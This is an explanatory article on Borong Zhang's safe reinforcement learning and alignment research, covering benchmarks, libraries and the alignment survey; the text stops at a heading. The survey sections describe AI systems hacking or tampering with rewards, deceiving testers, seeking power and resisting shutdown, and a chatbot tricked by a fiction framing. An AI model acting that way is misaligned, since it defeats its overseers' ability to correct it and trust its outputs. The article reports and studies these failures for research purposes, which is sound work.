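# Borong Zhang's work on safe reinforcement learning and AI alignment

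## Borong Zhang's record and the alignment survey

Borong Zhang is an artificial intelligence researcher who has published since 2023 with PKU-Alignment, Yaodong Yang's research group on AI alignment at Peking University. AI alignment aims to make AI systems behave in line with what people intend and value. Much of Zhang's work uses safe reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to seek high reward while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit. Zhang and various co-authors have built simulators and software for this technique, collected human judgements for training language models, and tried the technique on models that control robots. Zhang is also one of four lead authors of a long survey of AI alignment.

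*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robot safety, lists Borong Zhang under both the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University and the PKU-PsiBot Joint Lab. The project page for *VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later robot benchmark, lists only the institute. No first-hand source confirms a more recent post.

PKU-Alignment, the group around Zhang, says it focuses on alignment techniques for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. But three of the four projects at the top of its public code page are tools for safe reinforcement learning, and Zhang's papers also cover both areas. Yang's field is broader, including reinforcement learning, multi-agent learning and robotics, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang* page. The page also lists a second post for Yang, as chief scientist for language model safety at the Beijing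 Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Peking University also names Yang as executive director of its Center for AI Safety and Governance.

Author indexes need some care, because another Borong Zhang writes on inverse scattering and on ptychography, a way of reconstructing images from diffraction patterns. The csauthors page *Borong Zhang* credits a single person with 17 entries. Five of them are the namesake's, and the other twelve are preprints and published versions of eight works. dblp's *Borong Zhang* page, from a computer science bibliography, has the same problem on a smaller scale. With the namesake's work removed and VLA-Arena added, the main record looks like this (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML are machine learning conferences, and ACL is a conference on language processing):

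| Paper | Subject | Year and venue | Zhang's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe | Software for safe reinforcement learning | 2023 preprint, then Journal of Machine Learning Research | Third, equal contributor |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Simulated benchmark | NeurIPS 2023 | Second |
| SafeDreamer | Learned simulators for safe training | 2023 preprint, then ICLR 2024 | Third in the preprint |
| Baichuan 2 | Language models | 2023 preprint | Alphabetical list |
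| AI Alignment | Survey | 2023 preprint | Fourth, equal contributor |
| Aligner | Correcting language model answers | 2024 preprint, then NeurIPS 2024 | Fifth in the preprint |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Human preference data | 2024 preprint, then ACL 2025 | Third |
| SafeVLA | Safe training of robot models | NeurIPS 2025 | First, equal contributor |
| VLA-Arena | Robot benchmark | 2025 preprint, then ICML 2026 | First |

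Zhang is not an author of BeaverTails, Safe RLHF or SafeSora, three related projects by colleagues. Dai, Pan and others wrote the Safe RLHF paper.

Author order does not show who did what. A footnote to the OmniSafe paper describes Ji, Zhou and Zhang, who are listed first, second and third, as core developers who contributed equally. The VLA-Arena paper lists Zhang first, but the citation entry on its project page lists Jiahao Li first. Searches for Zhang's name found no personal website or individual public statement on AI risk, though either may exist. The views on risk in the papers are their authors' joint position.

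### Reward, cost and the Lagrangian method

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it try actions and scoring the results. The score is called the reward, and the agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A single score can leave out a lot; for example, a delivery robot rewarded only for speed isn't penalized for knocking over a vase.

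A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts the vase in a separate account. In the definition that Zhang and colleagues use for SafeVLA, the process has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of moving from one state to another after each action, a distribution over starting states and a reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. All of that is ordinary reinforcement learning. The constrained version adds one or more pairs (c, b), where the cost c is a number charged for unsafe behaviour and the cost limit b is the most of it that a policy may incur on average. Writing J for an expected discounted total, the task is

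$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le b_i \text{ for every } i.$$

So a policy π that breaks a limit is out of the running, however much reward it earns.

Neural networks learn by small steps towards a single score, which makes a hard constraint awkward to train on. The Lagrangian method gets round this by giving each cost a weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, and training the policy on a penalised score:

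$$J_r(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \left(J_{c_i}(\pi) - b_i\right).$$

The multiplier also changes during training. It rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls, but never below zero, while the policy stays within it.

In an example with a cost limit of 2 and only two policies, policy A earns reward 10 at cost 5, and policy B earns reward 8 at cost 1. Their penalised scores are 10 − 3λ and 8 + λ, which are equal at λ = 0.5. A scores higher when λ is below 0.5, and B scores higher when it is above.

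Now let λ start at 0 and change after each round by a tenth of the gap between cost and limit. Policy A scores higher in the first round and exceeds the limit by 3, so λ rises to 0.3. A scores higher again, and λ rises to 0.6. Policy B then scores higher, and because its cost is 1 under the limit, λ falls to 0.5 and then, if ties go to B, to 0.4. At 0.4 A scores higher, and λ rises to 0.7. After that the pattern repeats, with one round of A for every three of B.

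Over a full cycle, the average cost is exactly 2 and the average reward is 8.5, the highest that any mixture of these two policies can reach within the limit. But one round in four still has a cost of 5. A CMDP of this kind limits only the average cost, so it is poorly suited to problems where a single bad run would be intolerable.

The Lagrangian method is usually compared with reward shaping, which subtracts cost from reward at a fixed weight. In the example, a weight of 0.3 selects A and breaks the limit, while a weight of 0.6 selects B, so the designer has to guess in advance which side of 0.5 is right. The right weight also depends on the limit. If the limit rose to 6, policy A would be acceptable, but a weight of 0.6 would still select B and lose 2 points of reward. Zhang and colleagues criticise shaping for its lack of formal guarantees. That criticism is fair, though the Lagrangian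 method's guarantees apply to the idealised problem, and a network that learns from noisy estimates of cost can exceed its limit for long stretches. Even in the toy example, λ rises only because the agent runs the unsafe policy first, which is a good reason to do the early training in a simulator.

Whichever method sets the weight, someone still has to write a cost function that measures the right things. If it penalizes broken vases but not frightened cats, a policy can meet every limit and still do harm. This specification problem is one of the two main failures described in the survey Zhang co-wrote.

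### The alignment survey

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) aims to survey the whole field in a form that beginners can follow. Jiaming Ji, Tianyi Qiu, Boyuan Chen and Zhang are listed first, as equal contributors. The fourth version, dated 27 February 2024, has 24 authors, most of them at Peking University, and a sixth version has since appeared. Under Zhang's name, the indexes list the survey only as a preprint. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is a 21-page overview in Chinese, but Zhang is not among its four authors.

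The survey defines alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. This concerns a system's objectives more than its capabilities. The survey acknowledges that the field has no universally accepted definition and that "intentions" is ambiguous. Drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, it distinguishes a person's direct orders from the wishes behind them and from the preferences that the person's behaviour reveals. For example, someone who asks a video app for one more episode, wishes for an early night and habitually watches until two in the morning has given the app conflicting evidence. "Human" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to one user or to humanity.

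The survey argues for alignment research in three steps. Deep learning systems increasingly affect society and bring serious risks; misalignment is a significant source of those risks, though misuse and negligence also cause harm; and alignment research reduces them. For the largest risks, the argument depends on four conditions: people build superintelligent systems, the systems pursue large-scale goals, those goals conflict with human intentions and values, and humans lose control of the future as a result. The survey calls these likelihoods "non-trivial" but puts no figures on them. The figures it does cite come from opinion polls. In one, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, though the survey warns that such answers may depend on wording. The third step most needs experimental evidence, so the survey's support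 for it is limited by the experiments it collects.

### Why systems go wrong

Ji and colleagues trace most misalignment to two mechanisms, one of which is reward hacking. Designers can rarely measure what they want, so they train on a proxy, and a system can score well on the proxy while doing badly by human standards. In reward tampering, an extreme form of reward hacking, the system interferes with the process that produces its reward.

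Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is perfect. The survey's example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent was trained to collect a coin at the end of each level. When researchers moved the coin in testing, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still play the game well, but it had learned to reach the end instead of the coin. Nobody could have seen this from the training levels, because both goals led to the same place.

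According to the survey, goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer in great detail. If the people who rated its training answers would have marked this one down, the model has misgeneralised. If they had been rewarding detail because it looked helpful, the model has hacked its reward. The first problem could call for more varied training and the second for better feedback, but the answer alone does not show which problem the model has.

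Human feedback adds other difficulties. Raters disagree, bring their own cultural assumptions, and sometimes give deliberately biased answers. They may be unable to judge hard tasks at all. A reward model, which learns from these ratings to score new answers, can learn an incomplete objective, and a single model may fail to represent the values of a diverse society. These weaknesses are directly relevant to the preference data that Zhang and colleagues later collected.

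The survey then discusses "double edge components", features that make a system more useful and potentially more dangerous. The four are awareness of its own situation, broad goals, objectives that arise inside a learned policy that is itself an optimiser, and access to more resources. For example, a model that understands its circumstances may grasp a user's intent better, but may also find it easier to deceive its testers. Some of this is speculative, as the survey acknowledges. The evidence for the misaligned behaviours it discusses next is also uneven. On power-seeking, the survey cites a mathematical proof that optimal policies tend to seek power under certain assumptions, and tests in which RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) strengthened such tendencies in language models. A proof about optimal policies does not automatically apply to trained networks, and a model's answers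 to test questions are weaker evidence than its conduct.

### Four objectives and a cycle

What should an aligned system be like? Ji and colleagues answer with four properties under the acronym RICE:

- Robustness: the system works reliably, and keeps to the right objective, in unfamiliar conditions and under attack. A chatbot that refuses harmful requests until someone finds a trick wording lacks it.
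- Interpretability: people can understand the system's reasoning, including what goes on inside its neural network. Tests of outward behaviour can miss a system that deceives its testers.
- Controllability: people can direct the system and correct it, and it does not resist shutdown or a change of objective.
- Ethicality: the system upholds moral and social norms, for instance by not discriminating against particular groups.

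The authors treat the four RICE principles as intermediate objectives that serve alignment, in no particular order. They compare RICE with the "helpful, honest and harmless" standard for language models, which they consider too narrow, and add robustness and controllability as separate dimensions. RICE has no rule for resolving conflicts between its principles. If an operator orders something unethical, for example, complying would satisfy controllability but violate ethicality.

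A table links research methods to the four objectives. It lists controllability and ethicality as primary aims of RLHF and robustness as a secondary one. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs designed to make it fail, has robustness as its primary aim. The table shows what each method is meant to achieve, not whether it succeeds. Every governance approach has all four objectives as primary aims, so those rows do little to distinguish the approaches.

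The survey's other organising idea is the alignment cycle. It begins with alignment requirements, which specify the properties a system should have, in which settings, and how to measure them. Forward alignment trains a system to meet the requirements. Backward alignment checks whether the system meets them in practice, sets rules for its development and use, and revises the requirements for the next round. Suppose a developer requires a chatbot to refuse help with poisons and trains it to do so, but testers find that it gives a recipe when they ask for one as part of a short story. The developer then widens the requirement to cover fiction and trains the chatbot again. The survey calls for the evaluation and regulation in backward alignment to happen before, during and after training, and again once the system is in use.

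Forward alignment has two parts, learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift. Learning from feedback concerns how to judge a system's response to a given input and how to use that judgement. In RLHF, people compare alternative answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot against the reward model. The outstanding difficulty is scalable oversight, which means providing good feedback on work that is too complex for the people judging it. Learning under distribution shift concerns whether a system still adheres to human intentions and values, as opposed to whether it keeps its skills, when inputs differ from those in training. Sometimes the system causes the shift itself, as when a recommender gradually changes its users' tastes. Researchers can respond by changing the training algorithm or broadening the training data.

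Backward alignment consists of assurance and governance. Assurance gathers evidence about a system through safety evaluations, interpretability research, checks on its values and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. The authors do not think such evidence can be enough, because tests leave out much of the real world's complexity. They therefore include governance, which covers government regulation, companies' internal rules, outside audits and international coordination. They also discuss the open question of whether developers should release highly capable models for anyone to download.

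Safe reinforcement learning fits this scheme. A CMDP expresses a requirement numerically, with a cost function that defines harm and a limit on how much is allowed. Training an agent to stay within that limit, as the Lagrangian method does, is forward alignment. Testing whether it does, with a benchmark such as Safety-Gymnasium, is part of backward alignment.

### Uses, objections and rival maps

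Alignment researchers already commonly divided the field into outer alignment, which concerns whether the task a designer specifies matches what the designer wants, and inner alignment, which concerns whether the system's behaviour matches the specified task. Ji and colleagues report complaints that people use these terms in different senses, and that the division creates problems nobody needs to solve in order to succeed. In their own forward categories, feedback corresponds roughly to outer alignment and distribution shift to inner. These categories describe what researchers do, but they reveal less about what causes a failure, and the case of the harmful, detailed answer shows how much can depend on the cause.

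Some of the scheme's use has come from Yang's own university. A Peking University innovation centre lists RICE among his team's alignment achievements. The list also includes the "helpful, honest and harmless" standard, which the survey itself credits to Amanda Askell and colleagues.

Other researchers have started from RICE and found it incomplete. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) takes up the four objectives and proposes going beyond interpretability, in which people make sense of a system from outside, to explainability. A system with an internal model of cause and effect could explain why it expects an action to endanger a particular value. On this view, current AI systems are capable only of weak alignment, which resembles quick, unreflective human reactions. The objection applies to all four objectives, because a system could score well on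 them in every available test without understanding why an action is harmful. RICE leaves open whether alignment requires such understanding.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as alignment. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) describes the survey's classification and contrasts it with a 2022 scheme that treats robustness and monitoring as safety problems separate from alignment with human values. A chatbot that misbehaves when given a trick prompt has an alignment failure under RICE, but under the 2022 scheme it might have good values and a robustness problem. No experiment can settle the disagreement, because both sides could agree on every fact about the chatbot. A taxonomy can vary in completeness and clarity, and it can reveal that a topic has few papers, but labeling a failure does not make it easier to fix. One reader in the forum thread announcing *AI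 Alignment* called the survey "a grab bag of things", but praised its explanations of scalable oversight.

Later accounts define and divide alignment differently. Drawing on their own review of the literature, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) define value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents that must cope with the cognitive limits of both and with conflicting demands from different groups. The survey also describes alignment as a process, but from the standpoint of the people who design and govern AI systems, and its requirements come from them. *Human-AI Alignment*, a NeurIPS tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), has a separate part on the values of different groups, under the heading of pluralistic and collective alignment. In the survey, Ji and colleagues spread research on human values across all four of their categories. Governance, which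 is half of backward alignment in the survey, has no separate part in the tutorial's outline.

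## Safe reinforcement learning in simulated environments

An algorithm that keeps a robot within its safety limit on one task may fail on another, so researchers can rank algorithms only by testing them on the same tasks. Until 2019 they had no standard set of tasks for safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without causing serious harm. Ray, Achiam and Amodei noted in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that different papers used different environments and scoring rules, which made it hard to tell which methods were promising.

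The three OpenAI researchers released Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot has to do a job on a cluttered floor. It combines three robots, three jobs and two levels of danger to make 18 environments, and has nine more without dangers for debugging. The layout changes at the start of every episode (one run of the task), so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. Ray and colleagues proposed measuring the reward and cost of the finished policy, and also the average cost per step throughout training. An agent that crashes thousands of times before it learns to drive safely does badly on this last measure.

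Their first results compared other algorithms with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that they trained on reward alone. PPO-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, averaged 24% of PPO's reward across the 18 environments, and its costs above the limit were under 3% of PPO's. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update, earned 78% of PPO's reward but had 59% of its excess cost. This contradicted the original CPO paper by Achiam et al.

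Safety Gym soon became outdated because it relied on mujoco-py, which linked it to the physics simulator MuJoCo but lost support after 2021. It was also awkward to install. Its scenes consisted of basic geometric shapes, which made it a weak test for robots that rely on cameras, and it had no multi-agent tasks. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym to use MuJoCo directly and extended it. The paper lists Zhang, Jiaming Ji and Jiayi Zhou as equal contributors.

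### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety-Gymnasium keeps the three older robots: Point, which moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. It adds Racecar, which steers like a real car, and Ant, another four-legged robot. In the navigation tasks, a robot must reach a series of goals, push a box to them, press the correct buttons or run around a circle. It must also avoid dangers such as marked areas of floor called hazards, pillars, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins.

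In the velocity tasks, a simulated body such as a humanoid earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost of 1 at every step when its speed exceeds a set limit. The multi-agent versions divide one body among several agents. For example, four agents can each control one leg of Ant, with a shared reward but separate cost limits.

Some tasks provide only camera images, from settings such as a racetrack or a building site with fuel drums. In others, two robot hands throw and catch a ball. In one of these, a forefinger joint can turn 20 degrees either way, but the task assigns a cost of 1 whenever it turns more than 10. The companion library, Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO), contains 16 algorithms, each in its own file so that a reader can follow one without reading the others.

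### One navigation task, step by step

In the PointGoal1 task, the Point robot tries to reach as many goals as possible in 1,000 steps while staying out of hazards. The simulator scatters the objects at random. The policy then receives readings of the robot's acceleration, velocity, rotation and magnetic field, along with simulated lidar, which gives the distance to nearby objects in each direction. Each lidar sensor detects only one kind of object, and the one for the goal gives 16 readings.

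The policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for moving forwards or backwards and one for turning. The simulator moves the robot and returns a reward and a separate cost. The reward depends on how much closer the robot has come to the goal, with a bonus for arriving. The cost is 1 if the robot is in a hazard and 0 otherwise. Once the robot is inside the goal circle, a new goal appears elsewhere and the rest of the layout stays the same.

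Suppose a hazard lies on the straight line to the goal and takes ten steps to cross. Going through it adds 10 to the episode's cost and saves time, while going around adds no cost but leaves fewer steps for later goals. Under the cost limit of 25 that Ji and colleagues use throughout, the robot can take two such shortcuts per episode on average, but not three.

### How the algorithms compared

Ji and colleagues tested the 16 algorithms in 54 environments: 40 single-agent navigation tasks, six single-agent velocity tasks and eight multi-agent velocity tasks. The table gives some of the single-agent results as reward / cost. TRPO-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO. CPPO-PID adjusts the multiplier with a controller that uses the current excess cost, its accumulated total and how fast it is changing.

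| Task | PPO | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag | CPPO-PID | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.3 / 48.2 | 12.5 / 37.6 | 19.0 / 22.9 | 8.2 / 26.3 | 20.5 / 27.4 |
| CarButton1 | 15.7 / 398.8 | 0.1 / 11.9 | −0.7 / 26.9 | −1.7 / 10.0 | 1.3 / 43.7 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 43.1 / 57.1 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 7.9 / 17.3 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 12.7 / 12.4 |
| Humanoid velocity | 9,118 / 959.8 | 6,587 / 19.0 | 6,552 / 59.9 | 6,621 / 0.0 | 6,486 / 0.2 |

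The safe methods did best on the velocity tasks, where PPO-Lag incurred 98% less cost than PPO and earned 45% less reward. Averaged over the six single-agent tasks, all the safe algorithms kept costs within the limit, as Ji and colleagues write. On individual tasks, however, TRPO-Lag incurred more than twice the permitted cost on the humanoid, and PPO-Lag and another algorithm, FOCOPS, exceeded the limit on a swimming robot. With several agents, the Lagrangian method met the limit on seven of eight tasks, while a multi-agent version of CPO met it on four.

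Navigation was much harder. Of the eight safe algorithms in the main comparison, PPO-Lag met the limit most often, on 14 of the 20 easier navigation tasks, but it earned only about 36% of PPO's reward on average. CPO and TRPO-Lag each met the limit on eight tasks. Some of the successes also involved little progress on the task. On DoggoGoal1, PPO-Lag had no cost mainly because the robot hardly got anywhere, and it earned less than 5% of PPO's reward.

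The cost also swung above and below the limit during training, much as it does in the two-policy example of the Lagrangian method. PPO-Lag spent more of its training far above or far below the limit than CPO did. CPPO-PID's controller reduced the time spent far above it. Designers who use the Lagrangian method still have to tune how fast the multiplier changes, because the swings grow if it changes too fast and the agent takes longer to become safe if it changes too slowly.

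### OmniSafe and the problem of different code

Different implementations of the same algorithm can give different results on the same task. When Ji and colleagues ran CPO on the humanoid velocity task, their own implementation earned 71% of PPO's reward, OpenAI's earned 5% and a third library's earned 36%. All three stayed within the cost limit. A researcher who compared a new algorithm with the weakest implementation could therefore report a large improvement that was mostly due to flaws in that implementation.

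OmniSafe is a larger library meant to reduce this problem. Ji, Zhou and colleagues explain in *OmniSafe* (2024) that OpenAI's 2019 code had only four algorithms, had not been updated since its release and depended on an obsolete version of the software framework TensorFlow. OmniSafe puts a common layer, the adapter, between each algorithm and its environment. A second layer, the wrapper, handles tasks such as rescaling actions and resetting episodes. Researchers can then change the algorithm without changing anything else, or swap the adapter to change how safety is handled in the problem. The library also runs several copies of an environment in parallel to speed up training.

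The preprint, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OmniSafe*, lists 33 algorithms in several families:

- On-policy algorithms learn only from the current policy's experience. PPO-Lag and CPO are examples.
- Off-policy algorithms can reuse experience from earlier policies.
- Model-based algorithms learn to predict the environment and use the predictions to plan or train.
- Offline algorithms learn from a fixed set of recorded data, without trying anything new.
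- Others change the problem itself, for example by ending an episode once the agent has used up its cost allowance.

OmniSafe's developers checked their versions of seven ordinary algorithms against two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. On the Ant velocity task, PPO averaged a reward of 4,296 in OmniSafe, 2,607 in Tianshou and 1,781 in Stable-Baselines3. On the half-cheetah task, it averaged 3,507 in OmniSafe and 6,299 in Tianshou. Settings may explain some of the gap, since OmniSafe used the same ones for every environment and Stable-Baselines3 used different ones for each. The comparison is good evidence that implementation affects results, but it doesn't show that OmniSafe's implementation is correct.

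OmniSafe did not establish a common standard. Zhao and colleagues (2024) still considered safe reinforcement learning algorithms difficult to compare, and released another benchmark, *GUARD*, with its own tasks and implementations.

### SafeDreamer

Most of the algorithms in SafePO learn by trial and error, without predicting what an action will lead to. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the agent a world model, a learned simulator in which it can try actions before taking them. Zhang moved from third author to fourth of five in a later version of the paper, behind three equal contributors.

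SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, a world-model algorithm. An encoder compresses each camera image or set of sensor readings into a short internal description, and a second network predicts the next description from the current one and an action. DreamerV3 already predicts rewards from these descriptions. Huang and colleagues add a cost predictor, which learns from the costs in the agent's past experience, and a cost critic, which estimates costs beyond the future steps that the model simulates.

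The simplest version plans at every step:

1. It proposes many short sequences of actions and runs each through the world model.
2. It scales the predicted cost of each sequence up to a full episode. For example, a cost of 0.3 over 15 steps becomes 20 over 1,000 steps.
3. If enough sequences fall below the cost limit, it keeps the safe ones with the highest predicted reward. If too few do, it keeps those with the lowest predicted cost.
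4. It proposes new sequences similar to the ones it kept and repeats the process several times.
5. The robot carries out the first action of a final sequence, and planning starts again.

A second version adds the Lagrangian method. When enough safe sequences exist, it ranks them by predicted reward minus λ times the long-run cost predicted by the cost critic. This gives some protection against plans that look safe only because the danger lies just past their end. Planning at every step is slow, so a third version, BSRP-Lag, uses the world model only for training. Its policy trains on imagined runs of 15 steps, with a Lagrange multiplier on cost, and then acts without planning.

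Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks using only camera images as input. After 2 million training steps, its BSRP-Lag variant earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe world-model method, at 94.3% lower cost. The OmniSafe results for on-policy algorithms come from 10 million steps. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of DreamerV3, which does not account for cost, while keeping its cost close to zero. The other baselines included CPO, PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and a planner with access to the true simulator. Even that planner performed poorly on PointButton1, which has moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its short horizon and lack of a cost critic.

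A robot in these tasks starts in a safe place and could avoid all costs by standing still, so the result is impressive because it combines low cost with high reward. It depends on the quality of the world model. Changing the model's size or how it learned to reconstruct images greatly affected SafeDreamer's ability to reduce costs. No version was best on every task. Planning at every step earned more reward among moving obstacles, but only BSRP-Lag learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push the box quickly. SafeDreamer also has to train from scratch on each task.

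### Averages and accidents during training

The cost limit applies only to the average, so costs can vary widely between episodes. In the OmniSafe preprint, PPO-Lag's cost on PointGoal1 averages 25.8, close to the limit of 25, but has a standard deviation of 35. TRPO-Lag's cost has a similar average of 23.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5.

Ray and colleagues point out that the constrained framework also allows stricter rules, such as a cap on the probability of a high-cost episode or on the average cost of the worst ones. OmniSafe includes the Sauté algorithms, which add the remaining cost allowance to the agent's state. On the Ant velocity task, the Sauté version of PPO had a standard deviation in cost of 0.9, compared with 6.6 for PPO-Lag, but its reward was about 9% lower. On CarGoal1, a harder task, its average reward was below zero.

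Accidents during training are harder to avoid. In the Safety Gym experiments, PPO-Lag's average cost over all of training was still about a quarter of PPO's. Ray and colleagues argue that standard trial-and-error methods with no memory of past experience must keep encountering danger to learn about it, and recommend research on memory and world models. SafeDreamer follows that advice and reports safe behaviour from the beginning of training. But its cost predictor learns from the agent's own experience, so the agent has to commit some real violations before the predictor can learn to anticipate them.

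Offline training avoids new accidents by using recorded data. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) does this for driving, with a DreamerV3 world model that predicts possible futures and safety estimates. The recordings still need to contain enough dangerous situations to learn from, and the trained policy may face dangers on the road that they don't include. Ji and colleagues similarly note that Safety-Gymnasium results may not transfer well to complex real-world settings, and they leave tests on physical robots to future work.

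### What a cost function leaves out

The hand-written cost function in PointGoal1 ignores the one vase in the scene, so a robot could knock it over in every episode and still be scored as perfectly safe. Critics have argued that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost function.

Ray and colleagues reply that researchers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn reward functions. They also suggest that prohibitions should transfer between tasks better than goals. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, but a reward for assembling one product helps little with the next. The first point is sound, though a learned cost function can also be wrong. They acknowledge that the second is a conjecture. Benchmarks with hand-written costs can't test how well people's prohibitions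 can be learned. Ji and colleagues concede that Safety-Gymnasium doesn't cover every kind of constraint, in particular those that arise when people and AI systems work together.

Another weakness is that, in common driving benchmarks, a car incurs a cost only when it hits something, so the agent gets no warning as it approaches a barrier. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried to provide a warning using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. They used OmniSafe to train PPO-Lag agents whose reward included a bonus when the scene matched descriptions of safe driving. Matches with descriptions of danger, such as a car about to hit a barrier, could raise the Lagrange multiplier.

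The new method had mixed results in the driving simulator MetaDrive. In the hardest setting, the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but in the easiest setting it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. The medium setting showed no detectable change. The improvement in the hardest setting may partly reflect overly cautious driving, since 28.6% of the new method's episodes there had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% for ordinary PPO-Lag.

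Tetteh and Fleming then looked for an early warning of collisions on Safety-Gymnasium's FormulaOne track. None of the CLIP scores rose in the 40 steps before a collision, and the danger score had almost no effect on the multiplier. None of the policies completed a single stage of the route, and those with lower costs had mostly just travelled less far.

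## Human preference data for language and video models

Nobody can write a rule that recognises every harmful answer from a chatbot, although a programmer can write one that penalises a simulated robot for entering a hazard. Developers of language models therefore usually fit the scoring rule to people's choices between pairs of answers, as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training also penalises the chatbot for drifting too far from the original model.

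Reward models typically use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance.

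An annotator who can only pick one of two answers has to weigh helpfulness against harm when the more useful answer is also the more dangerous. For example, a complete recipe for methamphetamine helps the person who asked for it more than a refusal does. BeaverTails and Safe RLHF, two projects by Zhang's colleagues, have annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and Zhang's later papers build on them.

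### Two judgements for every answer

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) used Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to answer questions that earlier researchers had written to provoke harmful replies. More than 70 annotators then worked in two stages. They first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and terrorism, and marked the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Because they judged the question and answer together, a pair with a question about shoplifting could count as safe if the answer warned about the legal consequences.

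In the second stage, the annotators ranked several answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The drug recipe could rank first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer had to be above every harmful one.

BeaverTails contains 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs. More than three people on average labelled each pair for safety, giving 333,963 labelled pairs in total. The dataset also has 361,903 comparisons of answers for helpfulness and the same number for harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 81.68% of safety labels, but on only 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. A model can still learn a general tendency from many such comparisons, but a single comparison is weak evidence of what people want.

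### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, turned the two judgements into a constrained problem like those in Safety-Gymnasium. Their reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons. A separate cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels. For a pair in which people judged answer $y_w$ more harmful than answer $y_l$, the cost model's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big),$$

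where C is the cost score and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. Training makes this loss as small as possible. The first term shrinks as the more harmful answer's score rises above the other's, and the last two shrink as each score moves to the correct side of zero.

Suppose $y_w$ is harmful and $y_l$ is safe. Scores of 2 and −1 give a loss of about 0.49. Scores of 5 and 2 have the same gap but give a loss of about 2.18, because the safe answer now has a positive score. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and harmful, which comparing two answers alone could not establish.

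Dai and colleagues would ideally maximise average reward while keeping the cost at or below zero for every answer to every prompt. Standard reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limit the average instead:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0.$$

Here θ stands for the language model's parameters and d is a margin the developer chooses, so the cost limit is −d. Dai and colleagues train the model under this limit with the Lagrangian method, adjusting the multiplier according to a running average of cost.

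Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this process on Alpaca-7B. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded. On the team's evaluation set, annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. They also found the final model considerably more helpful.

The fall is large, but the evaluation set included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, so it probably resembled the training data more than an outsider's attacks would. The Lagrange multiplier also can't explain all of the improvement, because each round added new prompts and labels.

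A comparison with reward shaping better isolates the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but, as judged by GPT-4, still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. A finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have narrowed the gap, though one advantage of Safe RLHF is that it avoids such a search.

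### Safe on average

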